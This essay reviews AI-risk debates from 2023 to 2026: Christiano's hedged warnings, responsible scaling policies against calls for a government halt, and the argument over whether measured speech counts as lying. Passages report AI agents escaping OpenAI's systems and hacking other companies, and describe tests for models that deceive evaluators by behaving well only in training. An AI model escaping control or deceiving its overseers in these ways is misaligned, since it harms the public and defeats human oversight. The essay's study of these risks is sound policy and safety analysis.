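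Those incidents bear on the old argument about early failures. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name, recounts how AI agents got out of OpenAI's systems and onto the internet in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. As Christiano had predicted, serious failures came while people could still study them, but didn't force the industry to solve alignment before going further. Yudkowsky's side can add that people only learn from the agents they catch, and that more capable ones may be better at hiding.

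### The same caveats in a more urgent voice

Christiano's hedging hardly changed. In April 2023 he wrote that he used numbers to communicate his beliefs and didn't claim to have a calibrated model. In September 2026 he gave his percentages in a footnote, calling them "a way of stating my subjective beliefs" and again denying that he had a model that produced precise estimates. After the November interview, Häggström noted in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano was still careful to stress how uncertain his timelines were.

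But his warnings had become much more urgent. In 2023 they often came after a long list of conditions. He began his first Toronto lecture with what he called "the most important sentence", that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and defined "takeover" and "high" afterwards. According to Wells, he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He told Patel that the risk had gone from hypothetical to "pretty severe" over the next 6–12 months.

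Some of this might be because a public lecture invites plainer language than a technical interview. But Patel had also interviewed him in 2023, on the same show, so the host can't account for the difference between those two conversations. His new position at OpenAI doesn't explain it very well either, since a board member would normally have more reason to sound reassuring. More likely, he sounded calmer in 2023 partly because he thought there was more time.

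Beliefs about timing don't explain the hedging, though. By November 2026 Christiano's timeline was at least as short as the one Leahy called a joke in 2023, and he still stated it as a rough guess with a condition attached.

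## Policy differences: company commitments or a halt

In October 2023, Christiano was asking AI companies to promise to stop if their models became too dangerous to handle. Leahy and his colleagues wanted governments to stop the companies before that point. Their views of the industry were closer than their proposals, because Christiano also thought that companies were unprepared for very powerful AI and that, in an ideal world, pausing immediately would be safest.

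### How a responsible scaling policy works

The danger levels in an RSP depend on what a company can handle safely with its current precautions, according to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The version Christiano described to Patel has four steps:

1. The company lists the threats it is worried about, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.
2. It chooses tests for the abilities that would make each threat real, and decides in advance which results would count as a warning.
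3. It says which safeguards it would need for a model that produced those results.
4. It tests its models as they grow. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds the safeguards, and if it can't, it pauses until it can.

Anthropic published the best-known example in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and specified test results that would move a model up to ASL-3. Christiano described the consequences in his October essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). At ASL-3, Anthropic's security would have to make it unlikely that criminals or other non-state groups could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network. Even a government should be unable to steal them without significant expense. Before scaling past ASL-3, the company also had to publish a definition of ASL-4 and tests for it, with its board's approval.

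A threshold is only useful if testers try hard to reach it. Someone who had helped draft Anthropic's methods explained in the comments under Christiano's essay that testers should spend about $1,000 on computing for each task and count it as passed if the model succeeds just 10% of the time. The low pass mark makes sense because people can try again. At that success rate, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

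Patel saw a danger in announcing the results. If a company said it had paused because its model could help with cyberattacks, China might decide the model was worth stealing. Christiano replied that companies needed much better security before a leak could be catastrophic, which was why security came early in Anthropic's plan. He added that a company didn't have to announce a pause. It could say what level of ability it was prepared for, then improve its protection and raise that level before any of its models got there.

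### Christiano's case for RSPs

Christiano told Patel that GPT-4 posed little risk of catastrophe, so companies didn't yet need to be very careful with it, as long as they noticed when this changed and had a plan for what to do then.

Patel asked whether RSPs would only slow down the most responsible companies. Christiano accepted that a company might want to keep the risk it caused to about 1%, but then take bigger risks because its rivals were behaving worse. He thought publishing its policy would be valuable even then, because the company could point to rivals that don't take the same precautions, and governments could use the policy as a model for regulation.

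In the essay, he said he didn't expect every company to adopt an RSP or accept adequate oversight, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies would offer voluntarily. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate AI immediately. He supported RSPs partly because he expected them to make regulation easier, and said he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they would make it harder.

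Christiano thought that a global, lasting and enforced pause would reduce the risk further if it also covered some chip production. But he thought it would have major downsides and was unlikely to happen without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about a pause on training in the West alone, because chips could pile up in the meantime and development might move to countries with looser rules. He told Patel, though, that the chipmaker Nvidia probably couldn't keep up its production if AI companies stopped buying. He suggested that governments could already require better safeguards before anyone trained a larger model, or limit how fast training runs grow. He expected such rules to cause temporary pauses in practice.

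Christiano's boldest claim was that very good responsible scaling policies (RSPs), implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. In the comments he explained that he was imagining international regulation, and that the figure reflected the chance of seeing clear evidence of danger before a catastrophe. The standards would have to identify more than 90% of unsafe cases.

Detecting a dangerous system reduces risk only if people can then contain it. If the standards catch 90% of dangerous systems, but companies and governments contain only half of those, 55% of the original risk remains, with 10% from undetected systems and 45% from systems that were detected but not contained. Christiano wrote that almost all of the risk came from failing to manage dangers once they had appeared, so his tenfold reduction assumes success at the part he considered hardest.

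One critic thought the true reduction was closer to 1.25-fold, because alignment might be so hard that a pause of a few years would make little difference. Christiano replied that in that case a very good RSP would require a much longer pause. Another reader asked about the 15% chance Christiano had given in his April post that people would ruin the future in some other way, such as creating a permanent dystopia. Christiano said that RSPs would not address this. Even if they cut the other 31 percentage points of his 46% total tenfold, about 18% would remain.

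### The case for government limits

Leahy called on governments to shut down AGI development when he appeared on Clearer Thinking. He argued that a small group of powerful people were racing towards something the public didn't want, and that these people couldn't coordinate with one another to stop.

By October, his colleague Andrea Miotti, of Conjecture and ControlAI, had a much more detailed proposal. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) called for a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any model. The cap would be 10²⁴ calculations, which Miotti described as about the size of ChatGPT. Only MAGIC, a secure international consortium running the world's only AGI project, could exceed it. Companies below the cap but above a lower "danger" threshold would have to show a regulator that their plans were safe. Most AI research would fall below both thresholds and could continue as before.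 Governments would also hold emergency drills to find out how quickly they could halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

Miotti's main objection to RSPs was that they put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Suppose testers find no sign that a new model could help someone build a weapon, but aren't sure they have tried everything. An RSP lets the company carry on, but Miotti's plan requires it to stop because it hasn't shown that the model is safe. He argued that other high-risk industries already work this way, and that waiting for proof of danger is self-defeating when the danger is extinction.

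He had four further objections:

- Companies would decide for themselves how much risk to take, and could break their own policies if they thought a rival was more dangerous.
- Nobody had safeguards that could control the most advanced systems.
- Companies didn't have to say what they would do if they found that a model was dangerous.
- No set of tests could cover every dangerous ability.

The escape clause is a serious weakness, because a company is most likely to use it during a close race, when a commitment to stop is most needed. The complaint that companies didn't have to say what they would do is less fair. Christiano wanted them to commit to a pause if their safeguards fell short, and Anthropic had described the security it would need at ASL-3. Its plans for ASL-4 were vaguer, as Christiano also pointed out, but they included an "affirmative case for safety", the kind of proof Miotti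 wanted.

Christiano and Miotti agreed that nobody yet knew how to make the most powerful systems safe. Miotti concluded that a company could discover that its model was dangerous and have no way to fix it. But Christiano thought this lack of knowledge made a pause more likely, since a company that couldn't meet its own conditions would have to stop.

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute also wanted binding rules. On 30 October, the day before Patel released his interview with Christiano, it published *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023). The institute complained that AI was the only powerful technology without meaningful binding safety standards, and proposed some. Miotti quotes Tegmark as saying that "responsible scaling" sounded like the work of the lobbying firm that came up with "clean coal".

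The name had become important because the British government was about to host an international summit on AI safety. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists "responsible capability scaling" first among nine processes for companies. It describes this as a framework for managing risk as companies scale up their systems, which presupposes that they will. Christiano conceded that the name might be wrong, and that people could reasonably object to calling a 1% risk of extinction "responsible". One commenter said the real problem was the word "scaling", and preferred "responsible training and deployment policy".

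### Whether companies would stop themselves

An RSP depends on a company admitting that its test results are bad enough to require stopping, even though stopping would cost it money and help its rivals. Christiano hoped that publishing the rules would let outsiders judge them and press for better ones. Another supporter argued in the comments that a company's motives therefore hardly mattered, and that people should ask whether its policy made good laws easier or harder to pass.

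However, some people promoting RSPs had ties to the companies. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months trying to get companies to adopt them, disclosed in *We're not ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties don't refute his arguments, but they gave opponents a reason to want an outside judge.

The tests were another difficulty. Patel asked what would make Christiano comfortable releasing a human-level AI, assuming nobody could steal it. Christiano wanted two kinds of evidence.

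One test Christiano described was to give an AI opportunities to do harm, such as joining a robot rebellion, and see whether it took them. This works only if the AI can't tell a test from the real world. Developers could check this by training a model to spot the difference and seeing whether it failed. He expected sufficiently capable models to succeed eventually, and good behaviour in a test would then be much weaker evidence of safety.

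The other kind would come from deliberately creating a deceptive AI. Researchers might train a system to want paperclips, teach it all about its own training, and then reward it for collecting apples. A deceptive system would collect apples while it thought it was being trained, then go back to paperclips. If researchers could produce this behaviour in the laboratory, they could learn which methods detected or fixed it, and apply those methods to real systems with a margin of safety.

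This is a good answer to Miotti's point that no list of tests is complete, because it relies on understanding why a system might deceive people and not only on testing it in many situations. But companies were adopting policies before anyone had completed this research. A critic in the comments compared relying on known problems to "training on the test set", since a company might solve every problem on its list and then be surprised by one that wasn't on it.

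Christiano agreed that unknown dangers were a valid concern, but said that critics couldn't shift the burden of proof "by fiat" and would have to persuade the decision-makers. He would have voted for a lower threshold, or for stricter precautions on any system bigger than LLaMA, which Meta had released that year. But he wasn't the one deciding, so he would give his opinion and then look for a compromise.

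### Asking for less, and whether a halt was possible

That compromise was wise if each AI measure makes the next one easier, because governments can then start with what people will accept. But if governments will act on AI only once, a weak measure could use up the opportunity for a strong one. In the comments, the supporter who had dismissed companies' motives called this second view a "resource mindset" and thought it was simply wrong about politics. A critic responding to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum feared that RSPs would make people feel safe without protecting them, and would let companies shape the laws meant to restrain them.

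In *AI #35* (2023), Mowshowitz wrote that the policies might lay the groundwork for something better or become "safetywashing", an excuse for dangerous scaling. He compared the existing policies to IOUs, which are better than nothing but still have to be paid.

Neither side had much evidence. Christiano said he wasn't an expert on regulation and was relying partly on his impression that people with more policy experience agreed with him. He had mostly promoted RSPs where the likely alternative seemed to be less action. That is a reasonable defence of asking a company for an RSP, but a weaker defence of putting RSPs at the centre of a government summit, where stronger measures could at least be discussed. His critics also accused RSP supporters of keeping quiet about wanting a pause, which became a separate dispute.

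Leahy was less confident that a halt was feasible than his language suggests. He told Greenberg that he thought it was possible but wouldn't call himself optimistic. Christiano expected governments to need stronger evidence first, and thought testing under RSPs would help provide it. He put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would be triggered before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. Even if that estimate is right, waiting for the warning is reasonable only if people would then act on it.

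### Company policies and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, the Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covered a report in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The companies did worst on existential safety. Tegmark's institute, which commissioned the report, was not neutral because it had long argued for binding rules, but the reviewers assigned the grades.

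The retreat supports Miotti's objection that nobody could enforce voluntary commitments. It is less damaging to Christiano's position, because he had said his main concern was whether companies would adopt good policies and implement them effectively. But it weakens the case for relying on public pressure to make companies keep their commitments.

Supporters of a halt have not got what they wanted either, since there is no worldwide cap on training and no MAGIC. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) cited the bill as the kind of outside force that companies need, because they "will not self-regulate".

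Companies have nevertheless paused or delayed some of their own work. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

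OpenAI's September pause is evidence that a company can stop when something goes wrong, even in a race. But it lasted only 11 days, so it is weak evidence about whether the company would stop for years if alignment turned out to be very hard. Anthropic's delay is longer, but the company is continuing smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

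Amodei still opposed a general halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That leaves the decision with the company, which Miotti had complained about in 2023. Lifland wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China kept racing, he thought development should resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

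Even people who favour a global pause disagree about what one company should do without it. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticised the idea that a safety-minded company must stop alone whatever its rivals do. He thought such companies should keep their lead and use it for alignment work at the last possible moment, when they would have the most capable AI systems to help. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that a company could pause alone for a limited time, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. This would test whether rivals were willing to stop, and the company would give up much less than by leaving the race for good.

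### Christiano's call to stop work on algorithms

In November 2026, Christiano asked the companies for something more immediate than an RSP. He told Patel that their security was too weak to keep powerful AI from leaking or being stolen. Constantin reports that he wanted them to stop improving their methods for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning until they had fixed this. "I think they should stop that right now," he said. He expected the work to take months, possibly six to 12.

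Christiano reasoned that weak security would make it impossible to slow down later. Suppose an American company stopped because its AI systems were behaving dangerously. If China had already stolen the models or the methods behind them, China could carry on and overtake the company, which would then be under pressure to start again. Better algorithms make this worse because they are far easier to steal than a data centre full of chips. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms.

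Patel had raised this problem in 2023. Three years later, Christiano thought the companies had run out of time to improve their security while carrying on as normal. His request is still conditional, like an RSP, because work can resume once the safeguards are in place. But he now thinks the condition for stopping has already been met, so in practice he is asking for a partial halt.

Christiano was asking the companies to pause voluntarily, whereas Leahy wanted governments to make them. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board, and he admitted that few people shared his view. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he didn't say how many of them did.

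## The dispute over whether measured speech is honest

In October 2023, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, another of Conjecture's founders, accused some people in AI safety of lying about what they wanted. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they argued that these people wanted progress towards AGI to stop but publicly asked only for what seemed feasible. Their main example was support for RSPs.

### The argument

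Leahy and Alfour described a chain of reasoning that they said they had heard many times when talking to people about a moratorium:

1. It would be good if progress towards AGI stopped, but that isn't going to happen.
2. It is therefore better to ask for something achievable.
3. Anyone who asks for something that sounds extreme will lose influence over the achievable measures.
4. So it is best to choose one's words tactically, without ever saying anything false.

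They rejected the last step, arguing that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leaves others believing something false, whatever the speaker intended.

Suppose five researchers all want a halt, but each tells a government official that companies should test their models better. None of them has said anything false, yet the official concludes that experts think testing is enough. When a sixth researcher asks for a halt, the official dismisses her as a crank. Leahy and Alfour said they were in the sixth researcher's position. People kept telling them that theirs was a minority view even within AI safety, and cited the support for RSPs as proof. Leahy and Alfour concluded that keeping quiet was bad strategy as well as wrong, because it helped keep a halt outside the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people treat as respectable. The people keeping quiet then gave the window as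 their reason for doing so.

They criticised Dario Amodei for presenting a moratorium as an extreme position, ARC for presenting RSPs as a middle way, and Christiano for not calling for a stop. They praised Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares for calling for one.

Most of their evidence came from private conversations with people they didn't name, so readers can't check how many people there were or what those people believed. Someone who agrees in casual conversation that it would be great if AGI progress stopped may not be hiding a worked-out view, just as many people would say the same about war without being pacifists.

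The case against Christiano is easier to check, and it is weak, because he openly stated the belief that Leahy and Alfour wanted people to admit to. In his essay on RSPs that same month, he wrote that a lasting, enforced global pause would reduce the risk further than RSPs would. Holden Karnofsky, who was also promoting RSPs, was open about it too, writing in October that the world would pause if it were up to him.

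The remaining complaint is about emphasis. Christiano made his remarks about a pause during a long defence of RSPs, and a minister or reporter was much more likely to hear about the RSPs. But he also doubted that a pause in the West alone would help, so a prominent call for a pause would have misrepresented him too.

### Whether leaving something out is lying

Many of the replies were about the word "lying", and Alfour quoted some of them in a follow-up. Several readers said that lies of omission aren't lies. One argued that a witness swears to tell "the whole truth" as well as "nothing but the truth", so the two must be different. That reader planned to continue keeping their most relevant opinions private. Another agreed that people were being dishonest, but thought this was normal in public and that nobody should be blamed for it.

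Alfour answered by defining a lie as "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. By this definition, people can lie by accident, and lying can be right, as when a murderer asks where a friend is. He used "liar" for someone with a pattern of lying, which might last only while they worked for a particular company. He thought that if someone couldn't speak honestly in a job, that was a strong sign they should leave it.

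The definition is useful because it draws attention to what listeners end up believing, but it also removes much of the blame from the word "lie." If people can lie by accident or for good reasons, showing that someone lied doesn't show that they are a coward. Leahy and Alfour needed separate evidence for that part of their title.

Alfour also tried to explain how honest people could end up spreading falsehoods. Newcomers to a group raise objections, some of them good. Acting on the good ones would demand a lot of the group, so it develops answers that are just persuasive enough to satisfy a newcomer, and over the years it keeps the ones that work best. A sincere new member hears these answers, finds them reasonable and starts repeating them. Outsiders can then predict the member's conclusions from the group's interests.

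This probably happens, and Alfour accepted that it happens in every group, so it is hard to use against anyone in particular. A company's safety staff may have a standard answer because it is convenient or because it is correct, and the only way to tell is to examine the answer.

His practical advice was better. He wanted people to move important conversations into public, ask more and more concrete questions, and get commitments in writing. He warned against arguing with liars in private, because a liar who hears a new objection there can prepare a reply and later seem to have considered it all along. He also wanted people to make sure lying had consequences, but without insulting or excommunicating anyone.

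Leahy would struggle to meet the strictest version of this standard. Alfour warned that people who tell different audiences different things are lying to anyone who pays attention to them. In January 2023 Leahy said he had a milder catastrophe story for officials than the one he mainly expected. He also withheld his views on what AI still lacked, in case they helped someone build it. He could fairly answer that he told podcast listeners about both. They knew he was leaving something out and why, so they could allow for it, but the officials could do so only if they had heard the podcast.

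### A former colleague's reply

OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, was a more sympathetic critic. On the forum LessWrong, OliviaJ and habryka discussed the essay and the publicity campaign around it in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. OliviaJ agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but wrote that "the lying and cowardice frames feel off to me".

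OliviaJ had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but became more sympathetic to people working with the government after moving to Washington. OliviaJ had also long complained that Conjecture's advocacy was not cooperative or open enough. Habryka sympathised with some of the reasons government staff gave for being careful in public, but had little patience with others.

They were trying to work out how much openness anyone owes the public. OliviaJ wanted researchers to be able to work without having to tweet their beliefs all day. A common answer is that the field should have a "portfolio", with some people speaking out and others working quietly, but OliviaJ pointed out that this leaves open how many should do each.

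A narrower rule would be that anyone who publicly recommends a policy should also say whether they think it is enough. This would deal with the case Leahy and Alfour cared about most without requiring researchers to campaign, and it would have stopped the official in the example above from drawing the wrong conclusion. Christiano followed this rule in his essay on RSPs when he said the public should demand more than companies would offer voluntarily.

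### Whether tactical speech works

People who speak tactically also have to be right about step 3, that asking for too much would reduce their influence. A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a good reason to doubt that they are. They would have to predict how audiences will react, how allies and opponents will respond to that reaction, and what the press will make of it all, which hardly anyone can do. For years, many people who worried about AI avoided talking plainly about extinction because they feared sounding alarmist. Then AI improved, the public became interested almost overnight, and well-known outsiders talked about extinction without the careful preparation that was supposed to be necessary. According to the essay, most of the earlier work on building credibility probably still helped.

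The same doubt applies to Leahy and Alfour, because they were also making a prediction, that plain speech would make a halt easier to achieve. The Forum essay warns about this too, using the example of "Defund the Police", a slogan some American activists adopted in 2020 partly in the hope that moderate reforms would look reasonable beside it. Opponents attached the slogan to moderate politicians who had never supported it, and the reforms suffered. One commenter replied that some people who used the slogan meant it, and that asking for less would have been dishonest for them.

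If nobody can forecast the effects of either approach, the better argument for candour is that it lets other people find mistakes. Researchers who want a halt will hear objections to it and to their reasons if they state both openly, but only objections to testing if they ask for better testing instead.

### Why Christiano spoke mildly in 2023

People give mild answers for different reasons. A researcher who is asked whether AI companies should stop training larger models might reply, "There are arguments on both sides." She may be unsure, she may be softening her answer because of her job, or she may have a firm belief that she is keeping to herself.

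| What the speaker is doing | Reason | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | She is uncertain | Her doubts run in both directions, and she can say what would change her mind |
| Softening | She holds a post that limits what she can comfortably say | She spoke more plainly before taking the post, or does so after leaving it |
| Staying silent | She thinks candour would cost her influence, or has promised not to speak | She avoids direct questions, or the belief comes out later |

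Christiano's interviews contain a lot of sincere hedging. He told Patel that his own forecasts for 2040 were inconsistent, and later that the one he had given was probably too low. Someone using uncertainty to reassure people would have had no reason to volunteer either point. He also told Bankless, whose audience is cryptocurrency investors, that the overall chance of doom might be as high as 50-50, which someone choosing his words for tactical reasons would be unlikely to say to them.

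The possibility that Christiano softened his language is harder to rule out. ARC worked with the large AI companies in 2023, and he sat on Anthropic's trust, so he had reasons to be polite. But he criticised the effects of ChatGPT's publicity and was blunt about companies that might be mistreating their AI systems. His roles may have affected his choice of words in 2023, but he had written in much the same way before he first joined OpenAI in 2017. In a 2016 post he said he was "extremely unhappy" with "a significant risk of trouble", which is a strong reaction to a risk he described in moderate terms.

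Christiano did tell Patel that he thought a pause would be good on balance. But he hadn't disclosed that, when he left OpenAI in 2021, he signed its standard agreement for departing staff, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He first addressed this publicly in September 2026, after a LessWrong reader asked him about it. The agreement presumably still applied when he discussed ChatGPT with Patel.

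A reader described the standard agreement as lifelong and secret, and said OpenAI could make a former employee's shares worthless for revealing it. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the agreement but disputed the reader's account of its legal and practical effect. He said he had no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST or in 2026. The reader who had worried that the agreement might make him less willing to blow the whistle found his full explanation "pretty reasonable".

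Christiano criticised ChatGPT's effects despite the agreement, so there is no clear sign that it changed what he said. Still, listeners could have judged his remarks about OpenAI better if they had known about it. Patel did bring up Christiano's seat on Anthropic's trust during the interview. The undisclosed agreement is the closest thing in Christiano's known conduct in 2023 to what Leahy and Alfour were complaining about, though it concerned a company rather than his views on AI risk.

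### His statement on joining OpenAI's board

The dispute started again on 9 September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he was also joining the company's board, but the Foundation said he would be only a non-voting observer there. He would also sit on the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. He remained an adviser to the US government's centre for AI standards, but would recuse himself from anything there involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models.

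In the comment that the foundation published and Axios quoted, Christiano said that AI had advanced very rapidly, that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem" and that he was excited to help. In his own statement the same day, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term", and that most people could die. He didn't think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to make the risk acceptable.

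The two accounts don't contradict each other and both were public, but the milder one appeared in the news. Someone who read only the Axios report would have learned that AI leaders in general were alarmed, but not how alarmed Christiano was. Alfour had this kind of effect in mind when he defined a lie by what listeners come to believe, although most people would call the milder account a bland press quote.

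Christiano also told LessWrong readers that he had softened the tone of his statement because he was now a director. One commenter found this funny. They thought Christiano owed much of his career to writing about AI risk in a way that was "respectable, never rhetorically alarming", and so offering an optimistic counterweight to people sounding the alarm. He was now softening his tone further, just after front-page stories about AI systems committing crimes and the announcement of a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence.

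Another reader downvoted the joke as unproductive and thought Christiano was right to mention the softening, because people could then work out roughly what he would otherwise have written. A third considered the statement "relatively stark and concerned" compared with his earlier writing. This reader thought that being a director might have made it milder, but that the more immediate danger had made it starker.

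The commenters also argued about whether Christiano had ever been an optimistic counterweight. They largely settled this by distinguishing between two audiences. AI safety researchers had long treated him as the hopeful alternative to Yudkowsky, but he had done much less to reassure the general public.

The worst problem with softening one's tone is that listeners don't know to correct for it. Christiano avoided this by announcing that he had softened his, but listeners still can't tell how much to correct. His statement has a similar limit. He wrote that joining was not "an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. This is sensible advice, but he was about to see evidence that was unavailable to outsiders.

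### The researcher who left

One researcher, also formerly affiliated with OpenAI, resigned over the appointment from Constellation, a workspace shared by people in AI safety. The researcher thought that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety field during the previous decade, and that stopping this required people to be willing to "call a spade a spade" about what the companies were doing. The researcher took Christiano's new position as a commitment not to do so. Although Christiano was only one part of Constellation, the researcher believed that his worldview had influenced its strategy more than anyone else's, and so wanted no further connection with the workspace.

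Others doubted that Christiano was still so influential, since he had largely stopped posting on LessWrong around the time he joined the government. One of them suggested it was reasonable for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice to "talk sense" to powerful institutions from the inside, while others stayed independent and spoke freely. Another reader asked why everyone accepted that people had to choose between the two. This reader often wondered what Christiano thought about some new idea and no longer knew whom to read instead.

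Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on what a board member can do. One commenter quoted an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general that lets the Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. That is a substantial power on paper, but a reader objected that most of the danger comes from training models and using them inside the company, before any release. Another warned that a company can ignore its own governance rules.

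The researcher's prediction about how Christiano would speak in public has not held up well so far. Within about ten weeks, Christiano had given stark warnings in Toronto and called for OpenAI and Anthropic to stop work on their algorithms. He spoke as a private citizen, but he was openly criticising the company whose nonprofit board he sat on. Outsiders still cannot know what he has learned on the committee and kept to himself.

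## How hosts and reporters responded

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman had expected to discuss AI safety with Yudkowsky and then move on to cryptocurrency. When Adams introduced their next AI guest on Bankless, the economist Robin Hanson, he said that midway through the Yudkowsky interview he "got an existential crisis", as did Hoffman, and that the rest of their agenda suddenly seemed meaningless. Hoffman tried afterwards to tell him it was okay, but they agreed that they needed someone to give them another interpretation.

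The hosts took Yudkowsky seriously enough to drop their plans and look for a second opinion, but that doesn't show they had weighed his argument. One listener, in New Savanna's *A strange and interesting podcast on AI, AI Doom, and the future* (2023), thought they "got blindsided" because they knew about crypto and not about AI. Hoffman gave a similar account. He said Yudkowsky had led them along a simple, logical path to "a dead end for humanity", and he didn't name a step he could dispute.

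### Bankless after Yudkowsky

Hanson, who had been arguing with Yudkowsky for more than a decade, thought Yudkowsky's scenario relied on several assumptions that were somewhat unlikely individually and quite unlikely together. In the scenario as Hanson understood it, one AI system finds a way to improve itself that is a far bigger advance than innovations usually are. The method works on a very wide range of tasks and keeps working, and the system's owners fail to notice. At some point the system becomes an agent with plans of its own, and then its goals change a great deal.

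That makes about six assumptions. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the scenario would have less than a 2% chance of happening. They aren't fully independent, because a system that had improved enormously would also be better at hiding it, as Hanson acknowledged. His argument works best against a sudden takeover by a single system and is much weaker against the scenario Christiano described to the same hosts, in which AI is already running everything before anything goes badly wrong.

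Bankless published its interview with Robin Hanson on 17 April 2023 as *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*. The title did not express the hosts' own conclusion. Within days, Hoffman told newsletter readers "This is not a drill". He summarised Hanson as saying that doom was possible but not probable, called Christiano "the world's leading explorer" of solutions to alignment, and reported that Christiano's answer about the odds "wasn't too optimistic".

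The Bankless hosts had hoped Christiano would be more comforting. The show sold digital collectibles of its main episodes, and the OpenSea (2023) listing for his episode includes the line "We’re on a mission to calm our fears on AI". The artwork was generated from his remark about the most likely way people die.

Christiano's hedging seems to have made the danger easier for Hoffman to believe, and it gave him something to do about it. Hoffman called Christiano's 10–20% "low(ish)", then argued that it was still far too high when the human species was at stake. Readers can accept that argument without believing that doom is nearly certain. Adams had come away from Yudkowsky's interview with the advice to spend time with his loved ones, whereas Hoffman asked his readers to educate other people and make the problem "a big deal".

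The change has other possible explanations, though. Since the interview with Yudkowsky, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter. Hoffman cited Tegmark's call for a pause in support of his alarm, although he wrongly described it as covering all AI development. He also dwelt on Christiano's time running a team at OpenAI, so he may have been responding to those credentials as much as to the number.

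The newsletter was also an advertisement, and its only listed action step was to become a paying member and watch the interview early. Still, a crypto publication had little to gain from telling its readers that crypto would be worthless unless humanity survived, and Hoffman kept returning to the subject. In June he interviewed Leahy for an hour and a half in Bankless' *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb with Connor Leahy* (2023). Their topics included why Leahy thought government regulation was the easiest and most effective way to buy time.

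### Fridman, Greenberg and Scarfe

Other hosts' reactions are harder to interpret. Tegmark had been the first guest on Lex Fridman's podcast and was making his third appearance, so Fridman was likely to welcome him warmly. Fridman had also interviewed Sam Altman and Yudkowsky within the previous three weeks. He gave all three men hours to explain their views, and he can't have agreed with all of them. The episode's title, *The Case for Halting AI Development*, describes Tegmark's position without endorsing it.

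After Leahy's long appeal to ignore the incentives and take responsibility for the future, Greenberg said, "That's an inspiring speech." He then offered to speak for a sceptic, who could see how an AI told to make money might blackmail people or crash share prices, but not how that would lead to everyone dying.

Greenberg introduced several of his objections as common counterarguments, so they don't prove that he doubted Leahy. He also improved some of Leahy's arguments. He suggested that an AI told to make as much money as possible was a better example than the traditional AI that makes paperclips. When Leahy argued that past false alarms prove nothing, Greenberg gave the example of a chicken that expects not to be slaughtered and is right every day except the last.

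Greenberg gave his own opinions in a few places. He said it seemed "just a matter of time" before something like AutoGPT did something awful, and imagined it emailing real people. Leahy went much further and expected such systems to end the world. Greenberg also disagreed with Leahy about why people don't pursue their goals without limit. Leahy had compared people to wind-up toys, saying they try for a while and then stop. Greenberg thought people had many competing drives, such as protecting their children, which kept them from doing terrible things for any single goal. Leahy accepted this and said nobody knew how to put such drives into a machine. By the end, Greenberg had agreed with many steps in Leahy's argument but had never said he expected AI to kill everyone.

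Tim Scarfe of Machine Learning Street Talk had less need to take a side because he had Leahy debate opponents. The notes to MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023) describe Bach's view that general intelligence emerges from civilisations rather than individuals, which was a more philosophical challenge than any Greenberg raised. When Leahy returned to debate Hotz, the host hoped for carnage, which showed that he wanted a good fight but not whom he expected to win.

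### Patel's change of mind

Patel is the only one of these hosts who has explained in detail how his views changed. In the notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he wrote that he and Yudkowsky had debated "the main reasons I still think doom is unlikely". The interview lasted almost four hours, and he was still unconvinced afterward.

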